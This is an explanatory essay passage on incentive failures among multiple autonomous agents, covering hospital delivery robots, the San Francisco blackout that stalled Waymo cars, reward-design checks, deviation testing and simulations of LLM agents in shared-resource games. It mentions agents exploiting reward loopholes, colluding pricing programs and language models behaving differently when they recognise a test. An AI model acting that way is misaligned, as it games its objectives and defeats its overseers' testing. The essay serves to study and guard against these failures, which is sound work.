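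Nobody has changed the reward function. The nurse's trust was reasonable on the evidence she had, but acting on it weakened the check that had kept the robots from misleading her. If the robots are still learning, their behaviour may then get worse while her ratings of them improve.

### When unaided skill fades

A hospital that wants to take a job back also needs people who can still do it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for a loss of skill among experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. The centres had introduced software that highlights possible growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the large bowel. They compared examinations that doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

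| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations without the software | 795 | 648 |
| Share in which doctors found at least one adenoma | 28.4% | 22.4% |

An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer, so missing one matters. The fall of 6 percentage points is roughly a fifth of the original rate, and the 95 percent confidence interval is about 1.5 to 10.5 points.

The study was observational and didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer growths to find, or the doctors may have been busier. It also tested software that helped doctors see growths, not a robot, and carrying medicines to a ward is easier to relearn than spotting a flat growth on video. Still, the study measured how well people perform without the machine's help, which is what a fallback depends on.

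If skill does fade in this way, it can hide a bad incentive. A hospital whose staff could deliver 8 medicines on time would notice that its clashing robots deliver only 5, and would probably demand a repair. If the staff become able to deliver only 5 themselves, the robots will look as good as the staff.

### Twenty robots and one bottleneck

Staff can usually cover for one missing robot, but covering for most of a fleet is a different matter. Suppose a hospital has 20 robots, each of which fails on 1 percent of shifts. If the failures are independent, the chance that five or more fail on the same shift is

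$$\sum_{k=5}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.01^k\, 0.99^{20-k} \approx 1.37 \times 10^{-6},$$

or about once in 730,000 shifts. If every failure instead comes from a shared bottleneck that stops all the robots together, five or more fail once in 100 shifts. The table also gives a middle case, in which each robot fails by itself on 0.9 percent of shifts and a shared cause stops the whole fleet on another 0.1 percent.

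| Cause of failures | Five or more fail together | At three shifts a day |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | Once in 730,000 shifts | Every 670 years |
| A tenth shared | About once in 1,000 shifts | Every 11 months |
| All shared | Once in 100 shifts | Every 33 days |

In every row, each robot fails on about 1 percent of shifts. A hospital that bought robots based on that figure alone could not tell whether to expect a major breakdown once in several lifetimes or once a month. The middle row is perhaps the most useful warning, because a small shared cause makes a major breakdown about 730 times more frequent than it would be if the robots failed independently.

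Robots with the same reward function can also misbehave together, because they have the same incentives under the same conditions. If a busy day makes pushing in worth more than its penalty, that is true for every robot in the building. For the same reason, buying more robots of the same kind would not help a distant ward that a fleet scored on total deliveries has stopped serving.

### San Francisco in the dark

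On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Driverless taxis run by Waymo, which Alphabet owns, ran into a shared bottleneck. Waymo (2026) reported to the state's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a junction with a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it can go, and it stands still until someone answers. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked for confirmation in a short time that a backlog of requests built up.

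The sequence below combines Waymo's filing with text messages between the mayor and the company's chief executive, which Mass Transit reported in *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Some signals are already dark, and the cars have no notable trouble with them |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own buildings have lost power |
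| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:46 p.m. | The mayor reports a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 8:24 p.m. | The chief executive writes that all the locations the mayor reported are clear |

For five hours, then, the rule seemed to work. Anyone who had judged it by the early afternoon would have been satisfied.

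Waymo's fleet logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help, an average of almost two per car. In more than 96 percent of them, the car eventually drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which appears to confuse stops with cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages, which agrees with the filing.

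The worst effects fell on people who had not ordered a taxi. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. In its filing, Waymo mentioned two cases in which responders moved a car by hand, and said it could not speculate about their wider experience. Its representatives apologised at a city hearing in March.

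### A rule made for a smaller fleet

Waymo describes a rule that it applied across its fleet, not a car that had learned to exploit a reward. The company says it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The case is therefore good evidence about shared bottlenecks but not about reward functions.

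It does have the structure of the congestion problems in which each user slows the others. A car that asks for confirmation gets a second opinion, while the cars behind it in the queue get a longer wait. Some hypothetical numbers show how suddenly this can go wrong. Suppose 600 cars share 50 remote helpers and each answer takes one minute. Once the helpers are fully busy, they release 50 cars a minute, so

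$$50 \times (\text{minutes driving between requests} + \text{minutes stopped}) = 600.$$

| Driving time between requests | Time stopped per request | Cars standing still at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | About 1 minute | About 38 |
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 100 |
| 5 minutes | 7 minutes | 350 |

The helpers have time to spare in the first row, but in the last, more than half the fleet is stopped in the road. Bringing stops back down to one minute would take 100 helpers, twice as many as before. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, or one for every 43 cars. That ratio may be ample on a normal day, when few cars need help at once.

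The calculation leaves out that a stopped car can block others, which makes matters worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures from that evening. Clearing such a jam may require releasing particular cars first, which he suggests is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. If helpers answer requests in order of arrival, they may spend time on cars that are still blocked. Smith also raised the possibility that a car might reject its remote helper's recommendation, though Waymo's explanation doesn't mention this.

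Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This seems sensible because it uses information about the whole city that no single car has. But it also means that people check fewer junctions, so Waymo needs to be right about how well the cars manage alone. Waymo has some grounds for confidence in their driving, since it reports that its cars have 88 percent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers in San Francisco.

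A fix for power cuts doesn't cover all the events that can disable or strand many robots at once. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic after a fireworks display trapped dozens of Waymo cars near the city's Presidio park, and some ran out of power and had to be towed, according to *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, an entry in The Machine Record, an incident registry. A later entry, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, describes a flood for which the company said it had reduced its fleet in advance. The entry lists one car that blocked a flooded junction and another that the flood disabled. This suggests that withdrawing cars early helps, but the two events are too different for the comparison to settle it.

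Suspending the service was possible in December because San Francisco still had buses, private cars and human taxi drivers. Smith and Matt Wansley have called for emergency plans that also consider mass dependence on self-driving vehicles. If most households in a district had given up their cars, the fleet's safest action during an earthquake, taking the robotaxis off the road, would clear the way for fire engines but strand those households.

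### Agents that count what they leave behind

Waymo changed its rule after people had suffered the consequences. A designer could instead try to make an agent take account of other people's prospects from the start. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, add a term to the reward when an agent finishes its task. At that point it receives

$$\alpha_1 r_1 + \gamma\,\alpha_2 F,$$

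where $r_1$ is its ordinary reward, $\gamma$ is the usual weight on later rewards, and $F$ measures how well others can expect to do from the state the agent leaves behind. The "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the balance between the agent's own reward and everyone else's.

The researchers tried three versions of $F$. The first is the average of the others' expected future returns, and the second is the return in the worst case. The third penalizes the agent for leaving others worse off than they were at the start but doesn't reward it for improving their position.

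The agents learned with Q-learning in simple simulated grid worlds. In a shared kitchen, the agent cooked first and someone else cooked afterwards. The table compares an agent that had only its ordinary reward with one that used the average version of $F$.

| What the considerate agent did | Extra steps it took | Next cook after the ordinary agent | Next cook after the considerate agent |
|---|---|---|---|
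| Closed the fridge | 1 | Could not finish | No delay |
| Disinfected surfaces after using peanuts | 2 | Could not finish | No delay |
| Put the salt back within reach | 1 | Could not finish | No delay |
| Turned on the oven | 1 | No delay | Saved 2 steps |

A third agent valued only tasks it might want to do itself later. It wiped away the peanuts but didn't disinfect, because it had no allergy, so the next cook, who was allergic, could not use the kitchen. It also put the salt on a high shelf that suited its height. A delivery robot could make a similar mistake by leaving medicines where its gripper works best but a nurse can't reach them.

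More caring sometimes made results worse. In a test where two agents needed the same key to a workshop, even a small $\alpha_2$ led the first agent to return the key, with little or no loss to itself. With a much larger value, it carried extra materials for the second agent, and the two agents' average reward fell. In another test, an agent that cared strongly about its neighbour's garden built a fence around it, which forced a third agent to take a longer path.

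### Considerate robots at the lift

In the original lift example, suppose robots A and B each add $\alpha$ times the other's points to their own. If B takes turns, A gets $6 + 6\alpha$ by taking turns and $8 + 3\alpha$ by pushing in, so taking turns is better when $\alpha$ is above two thirds. If B pushes in, A gets $3 + 8\alpha$ by taking turns and $4 + 4\alpha$ by pushing in, so taking turns is better when $\alpha$ is above one quarter.

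If both robots have an $\alpha$ between those values, one pushes in and the other gives way, as with the medium penalty for pushing in. If both have an $\alpha$ above two thirds, they take turns. A considerate robot still gives way to a selfish one, which raises the number of medicines that arrive on time from 5 to 8. But its own score falls to 3 while the selfish robot scores 8, so a company might hesitate to send a considerate robot into a building full of selfish ones.

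This goes beyond what Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues tested. In their experiments, only one agent learned, and the others followed fixed policies after it had finished. They chose this setup because a robot's designer often can't make the people around it cooperate. In most of the tests, the agent knew exactly what the others wanted. The researchers warn that a wrong estimate of what others want could make a considerate agent unhelpful or even harmful. An agent might also avoid finishing its task, since the penalty for leaving others worse off comes only at the end. Different people's points may not be comparable either, the same problem of scale that can lead cooperative robots to neglect a ward.

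The effect of a reward function also depends on whose welfare the designer includes. Two pricing programs would have an even stronger incentive to collude if each were also rewarded for the other's profit. Including the passenger's welfare in a merging car's reward would stop the car from waiting forever on the ramp.

One of the experiments is especially relevant to dependence because it concerns what other agents remain able to do. An agent used a key to collect a parcel and then had to leave the key in one of three places. Five other agents might need the key, but some could not enter every room.

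| Weight on others' ability to do the task | Where the agent left the key | Others who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearest room | 2 of 5 |
| 5 | A second room | 4 of 5 |
| 25 | Distant common area | All 5 |

A hospital could similarly reward its robots for leaving the delivery round so that staff could take it over, with medicines labelled, trolleys within reach and cupboards unlocked for those who need them. The reward might keep the equipment usable, but it would not help staff who had forgotten the route.

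### Keeping a way to do without the robots

The hospital also needs a fallback that doesn't rely on any robot's reward. Suppose it keeps two porters on each shift, each able to replace one of the 20 robots. If failures are independent, three or more robots fail on only about one shift in 1,000, so two porters are nearly always enough. If all failures come from a shared bottleneck, the hospital is still 18 robots short on one shift in 100, even with both porters working. It would do better to decide in advance which deliveries can wait on that shift and which staff will carry the urgent ones.

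The fallback also has to work during whatever failure stops the robots. Remote helpers are a poor fallback if every robot calls them at once, and they may be unreachable in a power cut. Smith noted that a loss of wireless communications would have cut Waymo's cars off from remote help. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues that the federal government should require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. A separate channel for emergency crews would also help. A 2024 California law gave operators until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a human within 30 seconds.

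Someone must also have the authority to switch to the fallback, and a clear signal for when to do it. In San Francisco, the service was not suspended until nearly an hour after requests surged. A hospital could set a limit in advance, such as three urgent medicines arriving more than 15 minutes late, and let the nurse in charge stop the robots without first asking the supplier. If the nurse has to prove that the robots are at fault, medicines will keep arriving late while she gathers evidence.

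Staff then need enough practice to take over. The hospital could have them do the whole round by hand on one shift a month, about 1 percent of shifts, and record how many medicines arrive on time. The hospital would lose some of the benefit of owning robots, and patients may wait slightly longer on those shifts. If fewer medicines arrive on time from one month to the next, the hospital can retrain its staff while the robots are still working.

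## Testing incentives before people depend on the agents

If a hospital finds a bad incentive before it cuts the porters' hours, it can change the reward function and lose only some engineering time. Some useful tests don't need robots, so a careful team would start with those and leave trials on real wards until last.

### Adding up the reward by hand

Engineers can describe a few good and bad runs, add up the reward each would earn, and see whether the better runs get higher totals. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) presents eight checks for reward functions, including this one. It applies the checks to 19 publications on self-driving cars trained by reinforcement learning and examines ten in detail, mostly through correspondence with the researchers who wrote them.

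Knox and colleagues compared the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with the total for a car that stays parked. They could estimate both totals for nine reward functions, and seven of those gave the crash the higher total. Suppose, for example, that a car earns 1 point for every 10 metres and loses 100 points for a crash. Crashing halfway through a 5-kilometre trip then earns $250 - 100 = 150$ points, while staying parked earns nothing.

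Another check measures how much risk a reward function tolerates. If $G$ is the total reward for a run and a trip succeeds with probability $p$, driving and staying parked are equally good when

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash}).$$

Suppose a hospital delivery robot gets 1 point for a delivery, loses 10 for a trip on which it knocks someone over, and gets 0 for staying parked. On average, it earns more by going out than by staying parked as long as it knocks someone over on fewer than one trip in 11. To lower that limit to one trip in 100,000, the hospital would need a penalty of 99,999 points.

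None of the nine driving rewards demanded safer driving than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

A very large penalty can teach an agent that is still performing poorly never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a reasonably good policy, or gradually raising the penalty to its full value during training.

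At least 13 of the 19 publications used extra rewards to encourage particular ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. These rewards can have unintended effects. For example, a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

With several agents, the team has to choose its comparisons more carefully. At the hospital lift, the sum of the two robots' rewards passes the check. The problem appears only when the team compares runs that differ in one robot's behaviour and looks at that robot's own reward. That reward rises when the robot pushes in, even though fewer medicines arrive on time.

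These checks cover only the runs somebody thought of. A designer of the hide-and-seek game, for example, probably would not have written down a run in which a seeker rides on a box.

### Training one agent to do better

Training can search for runs that nobody imagined. The team freezes every robot's policy except one, trains that robot for its own reward, and compares its new average reward with the old one. The gain is called regret. Smith, Anthony and Wellman (2021), in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, define it as

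$$R_i(D) = \max_{d \in D} U_i(d, \pi_{-i}) - U_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}),$$

where $\pi_i$ is agent $i$'s current policy, $\pi_{-i}$ stands for the frozen policies of the others, $U_i$ is agent $i$'s expected return and $D$ is the set of alternatives available to it. The table applies this to robot A at the lift.

| Starting point | A's most profitable change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both take turns | Push in | 2 |
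| Both push in | None | 0 |
| Both take turns, penalty of 2.5 for pushing in, normal day | None | 0 |
| Both take turns, penalty of 2.5 for pushing in, busy day | Push in | 1.5 |

In the second row, the gain is zero because neither robot can earn more reward by changing its behavior alone, but only 5 medicines arrive on time. The arrangement is stable but bad. A positive gain can also be harmless, for instance if the robot has found a shorter route. The team therefore needs to record what happened to the medicines as well as the reward.

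Small gains in reward take many more trials to detect than large ones. Suppose a robot's reward varies from shift to shift with a standard deviation of 3 points. For a gain of 2 points to equal two standard errors, the team needs 18 shifts with each policy. For a gain of 0.5 points, it needs 288. The longer test may be worthwhile, because people can lose a lot when an agent gains very little. If the team trains several candidate policies and picks the highest-scoring one, it should measure that policy again on fresh shifts, since part of the high score was probably luck.

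Testing changes to one agent at a time can miss collusion. When the two delivery companies' pricing programs both charge the lower price, neither gains by raising its price alone, so the team finds no incentive to change. The team has to train the two programs for their combined profit to find that both gain by raising prices together. With 20 agents, the team would have 190 pairs to test, and larger groups could also collude.

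### Solving a table of trained policies

A gain in a deviation test shows where a problem could start, but the other agents may respond to the deviation. Empirical game analysis accounts for these responses. The team trains a small set of policies, simulates every combination of them, and enters the average rewards in a table like the one for the lift. It then uses the table to find an equilibrium.

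Smith and colleagues describe a common version called Policy-Space Response Oracles, which builds the table step by step. One iteration goes as follows:

1. Take the equilibrium of the current table.
2. For each agent, train a new policy against the other agents' equilibrium policies. If those agents choose at random among several policies, draw from them again for each training episode.
3. Add the new policies to the table and simulate the combinations that are missing.
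4. Solve the larger table.

Suppose the lift table starts with one policy per robot, taking turns, which earns each robot 6 points. Training A against a robot that takes turns produces a policy that pushes in, and training B does the same. The team then simulates the three missing combinations. If only one robot pushes in, it gets 8 points, a gain of 2, and the other gets 3. If both push in, each gets 4 and half the medicines are late. The only equilibrium in the new table is for both to push in. In the next iteration, training against a robot that pushes in produces no better policy, so the search stops.

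The table grows quickly. If 50 robots can each follow one of two policies, there are about $10^{15}$ combinations. If the robots are interchangeable, the team only needs to know how many follow each policy, which leaves 51 cases. With five policies and interchangeable robots, there are 316,251 cases.

Smith and colleagues reduced the training needed by reusing what agents had already learned against earlier opponents, or by merging several opponents into one. In Leduc poker, a small version of poker, and in an apple-picking game like Harvest, their methods used much less simulated training and found solutions at least as good.

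They also show how the search can fail in a rock-paper-scissors example. The standard method adds a policy that beats the opponent's current mixture, but the table still lacks the policies needed for the game's true equilibrium. An equilibrium of the table may therefore not be an equilibrium of the full game. To test their solutions, Smith and colleagues also tried deviations from separate runs. A hospital could similarly ask a second team, using a different training method, to look for deviations the first team missed.

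### Changing the partners

Agents that train together may work well only with each other. Carroll, Shah and colleagues tested this in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked (*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, 2019). Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. Each soup earns both cooks 20 points, so neither can gain at the other's expense.

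Some agents trained with copies of themselves, and others trained in a population of agents. The researchers also recorded people playing together and built two models of human play from separate sets of recordings. They trained another group of agents with one model and used the other in place of a person during the tests.

Agents trained only with other agents scored very well together but much worse with the stand-in. Agents trained with the human model did considerably better with the stand-in. The researchers then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. Agents trained with the human model scored higher in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two.

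Both players received the same reward, so these failures came from habits the agents had learned together. In one kitchen, the agents that had trained with copies of themselves used only one of two pots, and waited beside it while the person filled the other. In another, agents acted as if everyone would move around the counter in one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

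The difference between the agents was smaller with real people than with the stand-in. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people learned how to get an agent to perform well, which the stand-in couldn't do. This improves the score but could hide extra work for people. If nurses learn to step aside for a robot, its deliveries will be on time while the nurses' own work takes longer, so a hospital should also count how often people have to give way. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) similarly counted collisions between person and agent per delivery. In that study, 40 people played Overcooked with newer agents, and scores were still generally lower than when agents played with other agents. The researchers attribute this to differences in the players' experience.

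Carroll and colleagues thought that training in many different kitchens might teach agents more general habits. The idea seems partly right. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) varied both the kitchens and the partners. The researchers saved copies of the partner agents early, midway and late in training, so the new agent trained with both weak and skilled partners. The new agent also had to predict what would happen next in the kitchen, which is difficult without anticipating the partner's moves.

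In the human test, 73 people played in two kitchens with agents trained by six methods. Teams with the new agent scored highest, although it had never trained in either kitchen and agents from four of the other five methods had. Players also rated it as more adaptable and less frustrating. In tests without human players in 100 other unfamiliar kitchens, the agents that had trained in a single kitchen failed.

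In Zhang and colleagues' second task, where two agents had to meet at the same goal, varying the environment during training was not enough. Agents trained with many goal positions, but only with copies of themselves, coped with new positions. When both the position and the partner were new, they earned about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners. A hospital should therefore test its robots with unfamiliar staff on an unfamiliar ward, because testing each change separately could miss the problem.

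All these studies used short games in which both players had the same goal, so they provide little evidence about how a robot treats a person when it could gain by inconveniencing them. To test this, the hospital would have to combine the partner tests with deviation tests and include robots from other companies with their own rewards.

### Changing the number of agents

An incentive can be absent in a group of two and strong in a group of sixty. In a standard public goods game, each player has 1 point to keep or contribute. The game doubles the contributions and shares them equally among all $n$ players. A player who contributes gets back $2/n$ of its own point, so it gains

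$$1 - \frac{2}{n}$$

by keeping the point. That is 0 with two players, 0.5 with four and about 0.97 with 64. A deviation test with two agents would find no incentive to free-ride, even though the rules are the same at every size.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated this game and two others with groups of 4 to 256 players. In one of the others, the group avoids a disaster only if at least half its members contribute. In the third, the players harvest a resource that regrows. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini describe strategies in words, with instructions to be either selfish or collective-minded, and then turn them into programs. This produced 9,216 programs that could play without further calls to the models.

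Gemini's programs for the shared resource show the danger most clearly. In groups of four, they did well with any mixture of selfish and collective strategies. In groups of 64, even an entirely collective group earned a total reward only halfway between the worst and best possible. Claude's and GPT's collective programs still did well in large groups. But Gemini's programs were the most robust of the three in the public goods game, so a good result in one game did not predict a good result in another.

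The researchers also simulated 512 users who each chose a model and an attitude and tended to copy users whose agents earned more. The table shows the welfare remaining after 2,000 rounds of copying, on the same scale.

| Game | Welfare in groups of 4 | Welfare in groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

With groups of 64, between 81 and 91 percent of users ended up with selfish agents. Small groups probably did better because some of them consisted entirely of collective agents, which then earned enough for others to copy them. If half the agents are collective, a random group of four is entirely collective one time in 16, while a random group of 64 almost never is.

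These percentages are not forecasts for real deployments. The simulated users cared only about earnings, and the outcome was sensitive to how strongly they favoured successful peers, although larger groups were still riskier. The agents could not communicate and had only two possible actions. Willis and colleagues also used small models with little reasoning effort to save money, so stronger models might do better. They cite one deployed case that fits the pattern, in which programs collecting training data for language models made so many requests that some small code-hosting websites went down.

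A hospital that plans to buy 20 robots should run the deviation test in simulation with 20 robots, and again with the 40 it might own in a few years.

### Logging the outcome and testing again

In all these tests, the team should log the outcome people care about separately from the reward. Knox and colleagues recommend reporting both an agent's true return and its return with any extra rewards. Among the driving papers they studied closely, most of those that used extra rewards judged the trained cars by other measures, such as collisions, and only three of those eight also reported the return. Without the return, a reader can't easily tell whether a car crashed because it had learned badly or because crashing increased its return.

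At the hospital, if a robot's reward rises while fewer medicines arrive on time, the team should suspect the reward function or the building's rules. If reward and on-time deliveries both fall, the robots may be getting in one another's way, or training may have failed. The log should show each ward separately, since the average can look good even when one distant ward gets nothing.

The team also needs to repeat the tests whenever it replaces the model. A larger model can abruptly show behaviour that smaller ones never did, and Willis and colleagues found that different models turned the same instructions into quite different strategies. The team should start by replaying the deviations that the old model found, then run the search again with the new model as the learner, because it may find others.

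Agents also need to be tested again after longer training. Eight research groups told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had used trial and error, watching what the agent learned and changing the reward until it behaved well. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then usually train the final agent for longer than any agent they watched. The extra training may allow it to find a loophole.

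### Letting the agents in gradually

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends testing the whole system in increasingly realistic settings, because agents that are safe individually can still fail together. A team would begin in a closed simulation with few agents and a limited set of actions, then add agents and actions as its confidence in the safeguards grows. The framework also advises deliberately causing faults, such as delayed messages or an agent that stops responding, to see whether the system contains them or makes them worse.

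The hospital might next test two robots on one ward at night, then expand to several wards in the daytime and eventually to the whole building. The porters would keep working throughout, so that a failure would do little harm. Before each step, the hospital should decide which results would allow it to continue and which would require it to go back.

Even a careful rollout provides weak evidence about rare failures. If a hospital sees no serious failure in $n$ independent shifts, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate is about $3/n$. After a month of three shifts a day without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as one shift in 30. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the hospital would need 3,000 shifts without a failure, which would take more than two and a half years. By then it would probably have changed the robots' software several times.

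The framework distinguishes three levels of governance, and they affect which tests are possible:

- When one organisation governs every agent, it can freeze all the policies, retrain any of them and stop the whole system.
- When several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, each controls only its own agents. A hospital could train its robot against a supplier's robot only if the agreement gave it access to that robot or a faithful copy.
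- When agents meet in an open environment, there is no common authority. The hospital can test its agents against a range of invented strangers, but it can't know whom they will meet.

An organisation can move from one level to another without noticing. Suppose a hospital program orders supplies by email from a person at a wholesaler. If the wholesaler hands that job to an agent, the hospital's program becomes part of a multi-agent system that the hospital has never tested. According to the framework, methods for testing whole systems are also immature. Agents adapt to one another and repeated runs give different results, so researchers tend to simplify their simulations, which leaves a wide gap between the test and the deployment.

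### When the search finds nothing

Passing every test doesn't prove that the incentives are safe. A deviation test reports the best alternative that training found, and the best one that exists may be better. In the regret formula, the search covers only the policies in $D$, which is a small part of the full set $\Pi_i$ of policies that agent $i$ could follow, so

$$R_i(D) \le R_i(\Pi_i).$$

Even ignoring sampling error, the measured gain from deviating is a lower limit. A result of zero could mean that no profitable deviation exists, or that the team stopped training too early, used a weak algorithm or left out the busy days. In hide-and-seek, the penalties for going near the walls only delayed the trapping of the seekers, so a shorter search would have missed it. Language models may also recognise a test and behave differently in it.

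A team can measure how well it finds flaws by planting some on purpose. It might program the simulated lift to give priority to any robot that reverses into the door, then see whether training discovers the trick. If it doesn't, finding no flaws elsewhere is very weak evidence that there are none. If it does, the team has some reason to think it would find other flaws of similar difficulty, but not harder ones. The framework suggests a similar test for human supervisors, in which the organisation slips known errors into their work and counts how many they catch.

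When a supplier tells a hospital that its tests found no profitable deviation, the hospital should ask how long the search ran, which algorithms and how many robots it used, and how many planted flaws it found.
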